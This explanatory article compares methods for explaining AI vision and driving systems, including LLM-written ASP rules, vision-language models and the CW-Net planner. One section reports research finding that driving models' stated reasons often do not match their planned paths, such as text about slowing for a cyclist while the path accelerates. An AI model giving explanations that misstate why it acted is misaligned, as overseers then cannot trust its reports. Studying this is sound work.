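The lower figures overstate how well the models did. LLaMA 3 produced rules for only two of the eleven missing operations on the transit maps, yet its average there is 86.8%. This is because, where a model produced no usable rules, Eiter and colleagues used the score of the incomplete program, which can still answer every question that doesn't need the missing operation. An operation that nearly every question needs is a better test. Without the rules for `select`, which picks out objects of a given class, the GQA program answered only 9.6% of questions correctly. GPT-4o restored it to 100%, while LLaMA 3 reached 32% on average.

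The models may also have seen some of the missing rules in training, because researchers had published ASP rules for CLEVR years earlier. Eiter and colleagues therefore invented four new operations for GQA. GPT-4o wrote perfect rules for three of them and reached about 97% on the fourth, which asks whether one object is between two others.

The faulty rules were of three kinds. A correct rule for checking an attribute, such as whether a frisbee is yellow, is:

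```
bool(TO,yes) :- verify_attr(TO,TI,A,V), state(TI,ID), has_attr(ID,A,V).
```

The rule gives the answer "yes" at step `TO` if an object selected at step `TI` has the value `V` for attribute `A`. One faulty version contained mathematical symbols that the solver doesn't accept. Another added the condition that the object be burnt. A third gave the right answer for the current picture but, together with an earlier rule, made the program answer both yes and no about an uncooked red lobster.

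The solver always catches the first kind, but it catches the others only if an example exposes them. If the only test picture had shown a burnt object, the rule with the extra condition would have passed.

Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026), in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, gave language models an empty file instead of a damaged program. Each model had an hour, 100 training examples and a solver, and had to write the whole program by itself. Besides CLEVR and GQA, they used CLEVRER, a set of short videos of colliding objects with questions about causes and about what would have happened otherwise. The table gives the average over three attempts, each tested on 200 new questions:

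| Author of the rules | CLEVR | GQA | CLEVRER | Number of rules for GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.8% | 95.2% | 175 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 97.5% | 95.3% | 343 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 92.8% | 92.7% | 274 |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 41.8% | 86.7% | 65 |
| People | 100% | 77.5% | none available | 57 |

Three of these models wrote better GQA rules than the people did, but the people's score of 77.5% may be easy to beat. Eiter and colleagues started from a handwritten GQA program of 60 rules, and they write that it always answers correctly when its facts are correct. The scoring is also lenient for open questions, because an answer counts as right if it appears in any answer set. A program that gives both "red" and "blue" can therefore score a point.

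Higuera Ruiz and colleagues sort the failures by where they occur. A program may contain a syntax error, or the solver may be unable to replace the program's variables with actual objects. A program that passes both stages may still give no answer or a wrong one. GPT-5's programs gave no answer to 13.5% of questions and a wrong answer to 14%. Sonnet's programs failed on only 2.5%, but nearly all of these failures were wrong answers, which are harder to notice than missing ones. Several smaller models hardly ever produced a working program.

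Both studies gave the solver correct scene descriptions, so neither tested how well the rules work when a detector makes mistakes. The checks also rely on thousands of questions with known answers. People would have to label which car went behind which before a language model could write and test rules for hidden cars in the same way.

Opus also wrote six times as many rules for GQA as the people did. Every rule can be inspected, but checking them all means reading 343 rules.

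### Do people check readable rules?

For the car that disappears at frame 179, Suchan and colleagues print a rule that forecasts where it will be. With shorter names, it is:

```
position(Trk,T,X+MovX*N,Y+MovX*N) :- box(Trk1,X,Y), moves(Trk1,MovX,MovY),
                                     now(T0), time(T), T > T0, N = T-T0.
```

This is the misprint mentioned earlier: the rule uses the horizontal speed, `MovX`, for the vertical coordinate too. In the forecast, the car moves from column 631 to column 738 in 23 frames, or about 4.65 pixels per frame. From the starting point (631, 471), the rule therefore gives

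$$x = 631 + 23 \times 4.65 \approx 738, \qquad y = 471 + 23 \times 4.65 \approx 578$$

The printed forecast is (738, 495). The rule places the car 83 pixels lower, more than the 47-pixel height of its box.

The printed rule can't have produced the printed result, so the program that ran must have been different. The rule's conclusion is about `Trk`, but its conditions mention only `Trk1`, so nothing determines which track `Trk` stands for, and a solver rejects such a rule. Solvers of this kind also calculate with whole numbers, and no whole-number speed takes the car from 631 to 738 in 23 frames.

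Two neighbouring rules also have problems. One allows a forecast only if the hidden car's box lies entirely inside the other car's box, but at frame 179 the hidden car's box extends 29 pixels beyond the other's left edge. The second rule, meant to warn the vehicle about a hidden car ahead, refers to `interpolated_pos`, but the forecast is stored as `interpolated_position`. Unless an unprinted rule connects the two names, the program never gives the warning.

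Suchan and colleagues had already published all three rules in their 2019 conference paper. That paper also misspelt a name as `assignement_prob`, which would have stopped the solver from maximising the overlap scores. They removed the mistake in the longer preprint but left the other rules unchanged. In the preprint, they describe the journal version as final, so it may contain further corrections.

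Even if these mistakes are only in the printed listings, a reader who uses the listing to check the forecast is checking a different program from the one that made it. The rules are readable enough that finding the mistakes took little more than subtraction, yet they appeared in print twice. Suchan and colleagues released their framework in 2025, so outsiders can now run the rules as well as read them.

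### Testing a set of rules

The simplest test is a small scene with a known answer. For the forecast rule, a programmer could place a car at (100, 200), give it a speed of 5 pixels right and 1 pixel down per frame, and expect it at (150, 210) after ten frames. The faulty rule would give (150, 250). The horizontal and vertical speeds have to differ, because a car moving 5 pixels per frame both right and down would end up at (150, 250) under either rule, and the test wouldn't reveal the mistake.

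An ASP program can have several answer sets, so a test must specify whether a conclusion has to hold in all of them or only in some. To check that it holds in all, the programmer adds a constraint that forbids it and confirms that no answer set remains. To check that it is possible, the programmer requires it and confirms that at least one remains. Running both checks is useful because a program with no answer sets would pass the first. If the program uses weak constraints, the test should cover only the optimal answer sets.

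Useful scenes include some where the obvious explanation is wrong, such as when a car drives in front of a bus while the detector misses it. When someone finds a new mistake, the scene that exposed it should be added to the collection, so that a later change can't reintroduce the mistake unnoticed. Eiter and colleagues' procedure does this automatically with the examples its new rules have solved.

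Hand-picked scenes cover only what the programmer thought of. A solver can also search for scenes in which the rules contradict each other:

```
{ red_light ; officer_waves }.
stop :- red_light.
go   :- officer_waves.
:- not stop.
:- not go.
```

The first line lets the solver choose any combination of the two conditions. The last two lines keep only scenes in which the car must both stop and go. The solver returns one, in which the light is red and a police officer waves the car through. The programmer can then add `not officer_waves` to the rule for stopping.

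With `:- stop.` and `:- go.` in place of the last two lines, the solver finds scenes for which the rules give no instruction, in this case one with neither a red light nor an officer. Twenty such conditions give about a million combinations, which the solver can often search without trying each one. But it can combine only conditions that the program already contains, so it would never produce a scene with a flashing amber light.

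Another test is to remove a rule and see what changes. Removing the `select` rules greatly changed the results on GQA, which shows that the questions test those rules thoroughly. A rule whose removal changes nothing may be redundant, or it may never apply because of a misspelt name. This test would have exposed the warning rule that looks for `interpolated_pos`, if the test scenes included a hidden car that should trigger the warning.

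Eiter and colleagues shorten the programs that language models write by removing redundant rules. GPT-4o's rules for one CLEVR operation included almost nine unnecessary ones on average. The procedure takes out one rule at a time, runs the program on a sample of examples and marks the rule as redundant if the answers stay the same. It deletes all the marked rules at the end. As printed, this can go wrong when two rules do the same job. The program still works when only one of them is missing, so the procedure marks and deletes both, even though the program needs one of them. Deleting each redundant rule before testing the next would avoid this.

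The result also depends on the examples. If no child runs into the road in any of the videos, a rule about children doing so changes nothing, and an automatic procedure would delete it. Before removing such a rule, a programmer should write a scene in which it ought to matter and check whether it does.

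## How do these explanations compare with those of models that describe scenes in words?

Writing and testing rules takes a lot of work. A vision-language model, a large neural network that takes in images and text and answers in text, works without them. If someone shows it the video of the turning car and asks where the cyclist went, it might answer that the car is hiding her. It can also answer questions no programmer planned for, such as whether the road looks icy.

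Some of these models build on an existing language model. Flamingo, an early example covered by *Bridging Vision Language Models and Symbolic Grounding for Video Question Answering* (2025), keeps the language model unchanged and adds trained layers that connect it to the images. These models generate both the answer and the reasons for it as text. There is no separate list of facts and rules that a reader could consult to check whether the stated reasons led to the answer.

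### Do the stated reasons match the decision?

This is easier to test in driving models, because many of them produce a planned path as well as text. According to *NaviDriveVLM* (2026), most earlier systems use reasoning mainly as an added explanation, not as a separate step that controls the car.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the output of a model that reasons before it plans as

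$$\pi(a,z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\;\pi(a \mid z,o)$$

Here $o$ stands for the camera images and the car's own motion, $z$ for the written reasons and $a$ for the path. The model generates the reasons from the images, then the path from both the reasons and the images. Since $o$ also appears in the last factor, the path can depend on the images alone, regardless of the text. If the path could depend only on the text, that factor would be $\pi(a \mid z)$.

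The direct test of whether a model uses its stated reasons is to change the text and see whether the planned path changes to match. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", a faithful model should plan a right turn. Foutter and colleagues consider this impractical as a training goal, so they check consistency instead. Their model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and plans the path. They compare each step with the one before, starting with the images, and also compare the path with the justification. A model that used its reasons would pass all five checks, but so would one that planned the path separately and generated an explanation to match.

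They trained several versions on driving in the United States and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

| Training | Description fits the scene | Path fits the justification | All five checks passed | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 48.0% | 43.2% | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Then rewarded for accurate paths | 51.7% | 59.1% | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Then rewarded for reasons like an expert's | 76.9% | 64.8% | 57.5% | 4.28 |
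| Then rewarded for accurate paths and consistency | 69.2% | 71.1% | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Even the most consistent version failed at least one check in nearly 40% of cases. Its description didn't fit the scene in 31% of cases, which includes any mismatch, not only descriptions of absent objects.

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did the judging. It agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. But the consistency reward came from a network trained on Gemini's judgements, which gives the last row an advantage.

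Foutter and colleagues also used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. Going by the published percentages, their own model's reasons addressed the hazard properly in 12 scenes, its path responded properly in 21, and the two were properly linked in 5. In at least nine scenes, the path responded properly to a hazard that the reasons did not properly address. Their model properly linked reasons and path in 7.6% of scenes, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, an existing driving model. This difference, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement, is five scenes against three. The pictures were unlike anything the models had trained on, so we can't infer from the low scores how the models would handle a real fire.

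In one of these scenes, a version rewarded only for accurate paths produced text about slowing down for a cyclist, but its path had the car speeding up.

The text may still have an effect. *GridDriver* (2026) presents a driving planner that also writes explanations, and reports that changing the language influences the plan. It also lists visual grounding and consistent reasoning as remaining problems.

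### Answering questions about photographs with rules

GS-VQA answers questions about ordinary photographs, as a vision-language model does, but derives the answers with ASP. Eiter, Hadl and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Zero-Shot Visual Question Answering via Logic-Based Reasoning*, built it from existing networks without training them further on the task, which is what "zero-shot" means. For the question "What is the person in front of?", it works like this:

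1. The language model GPT-4o translates the question into a short sequence of operations, and lists the classes, attributes and relations to look for.
2. OWL-ViT, a detector that accepts class names as text, searches the picture for the listed classes.
3. CLIP, a network that scores how well a phrase fits an image, checks the attributes. Relations come from the positions of the boxes or from CLIP.
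4. The system writes the results as facts. Together they form a *scene graph*, with objects as nodes and relations as links.
5. An ASP solver applies a fixed set of rules to the facts and the translated question.
6. xclingo, the justification tool described earlier, prints the derivation in English.

The translated question and part of the scene graph are:

```
scene(0).   select(1,0,person).
relate(2,1,_,in_front_of,subject).   query(3,2,class).   end(3).

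has_attr(o1,class,person).
has_rel(in_front_of,o1,o12).   has_attr(o12,class,sky).
has_rel(in_front_of,o1,o0).    has_attr(o0,class,glove).
```

The first number in each operation identifies the step, and the second identifies the earlier step whose result it uses. Step 1 selects the person, step 2 finds what the person is in front of, and step 3 looks up that object's class. The rules that carry out these steps are the same for every question, and are the ones Eiter and colleagues had language models repair.

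The solver returns two answer sets for this question, one with "glove" and one with "sky", which is the expected answer. The derivation of "glove" shows that the system selected object o1 as the person, found that o1 is in front of o0, and identified o0 as a glove. A reader can see at once that the second step is the problem, since the relation "in front of" is too vague to separate the background from other things behind the person.

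However, the published listing contains a slip. The facts put the relation's name first in `has_rel`, but the rule puts it second, so they would not match and the solver could derive neither answer. The derivations must have come from a different program.

Searching only for what the question requires keeps the scene graph small and leaves out irrelevant detections, but the graph may lack something nobody thought to ask about. For example, "Why is the car braking?" doesn't mention a cyclist, so the language model would have to guess that the detector should look for one.

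### Where the wrong answers come from

GS-VQA got 36.2% of 500 questions from GQA right. Hadl (2023), in *GS-VQA Zero-Shot Neural-Symbolic Visual Question Answering with Vision-Language Models*, had tested an earlier version on about 12,400 questions and compared it with other systems:

| System | How it gets the answer | GQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FewVLM | One network | 29.3% |
| GS-VQA, first version | ASP rules | 39.5% |
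| BLIP-2 | One network | 44.7% |
| ViperGPT | A Python program for each question | 48.1% |
| CodeVQA | A Python program for each question | 49.0% |
| CRF, trained on GQA | One network | 72.1% |

The first version had an easier task than its competitors because it started from GQA's ready-made translations of the questions. All of these systems date from 2023 or earlier, and vision-language models have improved a lot since then. GS-VQA could also improve, since its detector and language model can be replaced, but based on the table, accuracy is not a reason to choose rules.

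In the later test, GPT-4o translated 422 of the 500 questions correctly (84.4%), but only 181 answers were right. So at least 241 questions were translated correctly but answered wrongly, which is at least three quarters of the 319 errors. The rules give the right answer when the scene description is perfect, so most of the errors must come from the facts about the picture, or from answers that differ from GQA's only in wording.

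Relations appear to be a particular weakness in Hadl's results. When a question offered a choice of relations, such as left or right, the first version used CLIP to choose and was correct 49.8% of the time, about the same as chance. In a separate test, CLIP judged only 56.3% of relations correctly, and the published precision and recall imply that guessing would have got half of them right. Hadl then computed common spatial relations, including left and right, by comparing the coordinates of the boxes instead. Accuracy on these choices rose to 66.4%, although accuracy on all questions rose only from 39.5% to 40.6%.

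GQA accepts only one answer per question, so some answers marked wrong are reasonable. Hadl estimates that 602 of the 7,928 open questions (those without a yes-or-no answer) got an answer close in meaning to the expected one, as with "kitten" and "cat". Counting these as right would raise accuracy on open questions from 30.6% to 38.2%. The system left only 294 open questions unanswered, so it usually returns an answer even when a fact is missing or wrong.

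The derivations make such errors easier to trace, but a wrong answer comes with a derivation just as complete as a right one.

### Explaining another model's answer

Eiter and colleagues also use GS-VQA to explain answers from less transparent models. In the example with the glove, Eiter and colleagues add a constraint that requires the answer to be "sky". In ASP, it can be as short as this:

```
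:- not ans(sky).
```

The solver discards the answer set with "glove", and xclingo prints the derivation of "sky". The required answer can come from a person or another model. If a vision-language model answers "sky" without giving reasons, the derivation shows that GS-VQA's facts and rules support this answer.

GS-VQA's derivation doesn't show how the vision-language model reached its answer, because GS-VQA would have produced an equally tidy derivation if the model had answered "glove". The model never used the box around the person or the fact `has_rel(in_front_of,o1,o12)`. It may have answered "sky" because so many outdoor photographs have sky behind the people in them.

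To learn about the other model, someone would have to change its input, for example by replacing the sky with a wall, and ask the question again. They could use GS-VQA's derivation to help choose the change.

A missing derivation is also weak evidence that an answer is wrong, because OWL-ViT may have overlooked the relevant object. GS-VQA's own facts are wrong often enough that nobody should reject an answer only because it lacks a derivation.

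### Programs written for a single question

ViperGPT and VisProg, both published in 2023, divide the work differently. A language model writes a short program for each question, and the program calls detectors and other networks to answer it. For "Which car is closest to the cyclist?", the program might be:

```
cyclists = find(image, "cyclist")
cars = find(image, "car")
if not cyclists:
    return "there is no cyclist"
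return closest(cars, cyclists[0])
```

Running these lines produces the answer, so if the system logs what each call returned, the log is a faithful account down to the level of the calls. Eiter and colleagues fairly object that such systems lack the formal semantics and derivations of logic, but a log of a short Python program can be just as easy to follow. A bigger practical difference is that GS-VQA's rules stay the same, so an expert can check them once, while these systems write a new program for each question, which may contain a new mistake.

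In the example, when the turning car hides the cyclist, `find` returns nothing and the program reports that there is no cyclist. This is the closed-world assumption again, this time in Python code written by a language model. A user who sees only the answer has no reason to suspect it.

A program can also leave the hard part of a question to another model. Hadl notes that ViperGPT's programs may query BLIP-2, and CodeVQA's may query a system called PnP-VQA. If a line queries BLIP-2 about whether a man looks angry, the log contains only "yes". Hadl therefore treats BLIP-2 and PnP-VQA as the baselines. Writing programs added 3.4 points to the baseline score for ViperGPT (48.1% against 44.7%) and 6.7 for CodeVQA (49.0% against 42.3%), which also received example programs written by experts. The programs helped, but the networks they called could already answer most of the questions that the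 full systems got right.

### Searching a video with a formula

For video, a system can translate the question into temporal logic instead of Python. The monitors described earlier use such formulas to catch a detector's mistakes, but here the formula describes what the user wants to find. With $c$ for "the cyclist is visible" and $\Diamond$ for "now or in some later frame", a search for a cyclist who disappears and returns is

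$$\Diamond\,(c \wedge \Diamond\,(\neg c \wedge \Diamond\, c))$$

A detector or vision-language model scores $c$ in every frame, and a separate procedure computes the probability that the whole formula holds. Suppose a clip has three frames with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. The only pattern that satisfies the formula is visible, not visible, visible. If the scores are calibrated and the errors independent, its probability is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.648.

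The network only has to assess single frames, and the formula handles their order, so nothing is lost just because the video is long. The result also includes frame numbers, so it is easy to check. But the formula describes only what was visible, so it can't distinguish a hidden cyclist from one the network missed. To do that, it would need statements about other objects and their positions, which would make it begin to resemble Suchan and colleagues' rules for hidden objects.

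### A planner that has to use named concepts

Motional, a company that develops self-driving cars, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put readable concepts inside a neural planner instead of replacing it or prompting it for reasons. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) first described the method, called CW-Net, and a version appeared in *Nature* in September 2026.

A neural planner turns sensor data into an internal summary of the scene and then turns the summary into a path. Between these two stages, CW-Net translates the summary into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", which the last part of the planner has to use to choose the path. A screen shows the concepts while the car drives. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports 130 million training examples, each with several labelled concepts.

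Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, describes a test in which a real car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator assumed that the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. This false message was very useful for understanding the planner because it revealed what the planner was wrongly responding to. A logic program working from the detector's boxes might have described the scene correctly and missed the fault.

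In the other case, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist. The safety driver thought the planner was responding to the cyclist, but the expected concept was missing from the screen, which indicated that it wasn't. A separate emergency system was braking at the last moment. MIT News writes that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, whereas Tomov, who works at Motional and is a senior author of the paper, writes that the car did detect her but the planner didn't base its decisions on her. In both accounts, the concepts didn't explain why the car stopped, because they cover only the planner.

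Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the planner acts only on the concepts. This links the explanation to the car's driving much more strongly than generating text alongside the path does. The explanation may still be incomplete. If the planner receives the concepts as scores, small differences between scores, such as 0.71 and 0.74, could carry information about something else in the scene, and a passenger who reads "close to cyclist" wouldn't know. Researchers could test for this by rounding the scores and checking whether the car drives differently.

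MIT News reports, without giving a figure, that the large labelled data set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in many settings. The explanations also helped both the safety driver on the track and participants in online studies with scenes from Las Vegas predict what the car would do. An explanation can help even when its concept doesn't match what is on the road, because predicting the planner requires knowing what it responds to. Tomov says adding CW-Net changed driving performance by less than 1%.

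### Choosing between them

| Approach | What it can cover | Link between explanation and output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | Almost any question | None guaranteed | Running a large network |
| Program for each question | Whatever its tools can recognise | Exact, down to each tool's result | Checking a new program every time |
| Fixed ASP rules | Whatever the rules and detector have terms for | Exact, down to the detector's facts | Writing and testing the rules |
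| CW-Net | The concepts labelled for training | Built in, but only for the planner | Millions of labelled scenes |

A vision-language model is the obvious choice for a passenger with an unexpected question, because the other systems would often have no answer. Its reasons may well be true of the scene, and a person can compare them with the video, but they shouldn't count as evidence of why the car braked. An engineer who wants to know what a neural planner responds to would learn more from CW-Net, or from changing the input and seeing how the planned path changes.

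Fixed rules are most useful when the same few questions keep coming up and someone has to defend the answers, as after a collision. They can also be quick. The first version of GS-VQA took a median of 0.72 seconds per question on a home computer with a powerful graphics card, not counting the time spent translating the question.

The approaches also work together. A vision-language model could suggest that the cyclist is behind the car, and a logic program could check whether the car's box overlaps her predicted position and whether the car is nearer to the camera. If the facts contradict the suggestion, somebody should look at the frame. If the facts are consistent with it, their agreement is stronger evidence when the program's boxes come from a separate detector, because a model that supplies both the suggestion and the facts could make the same mistake in both.
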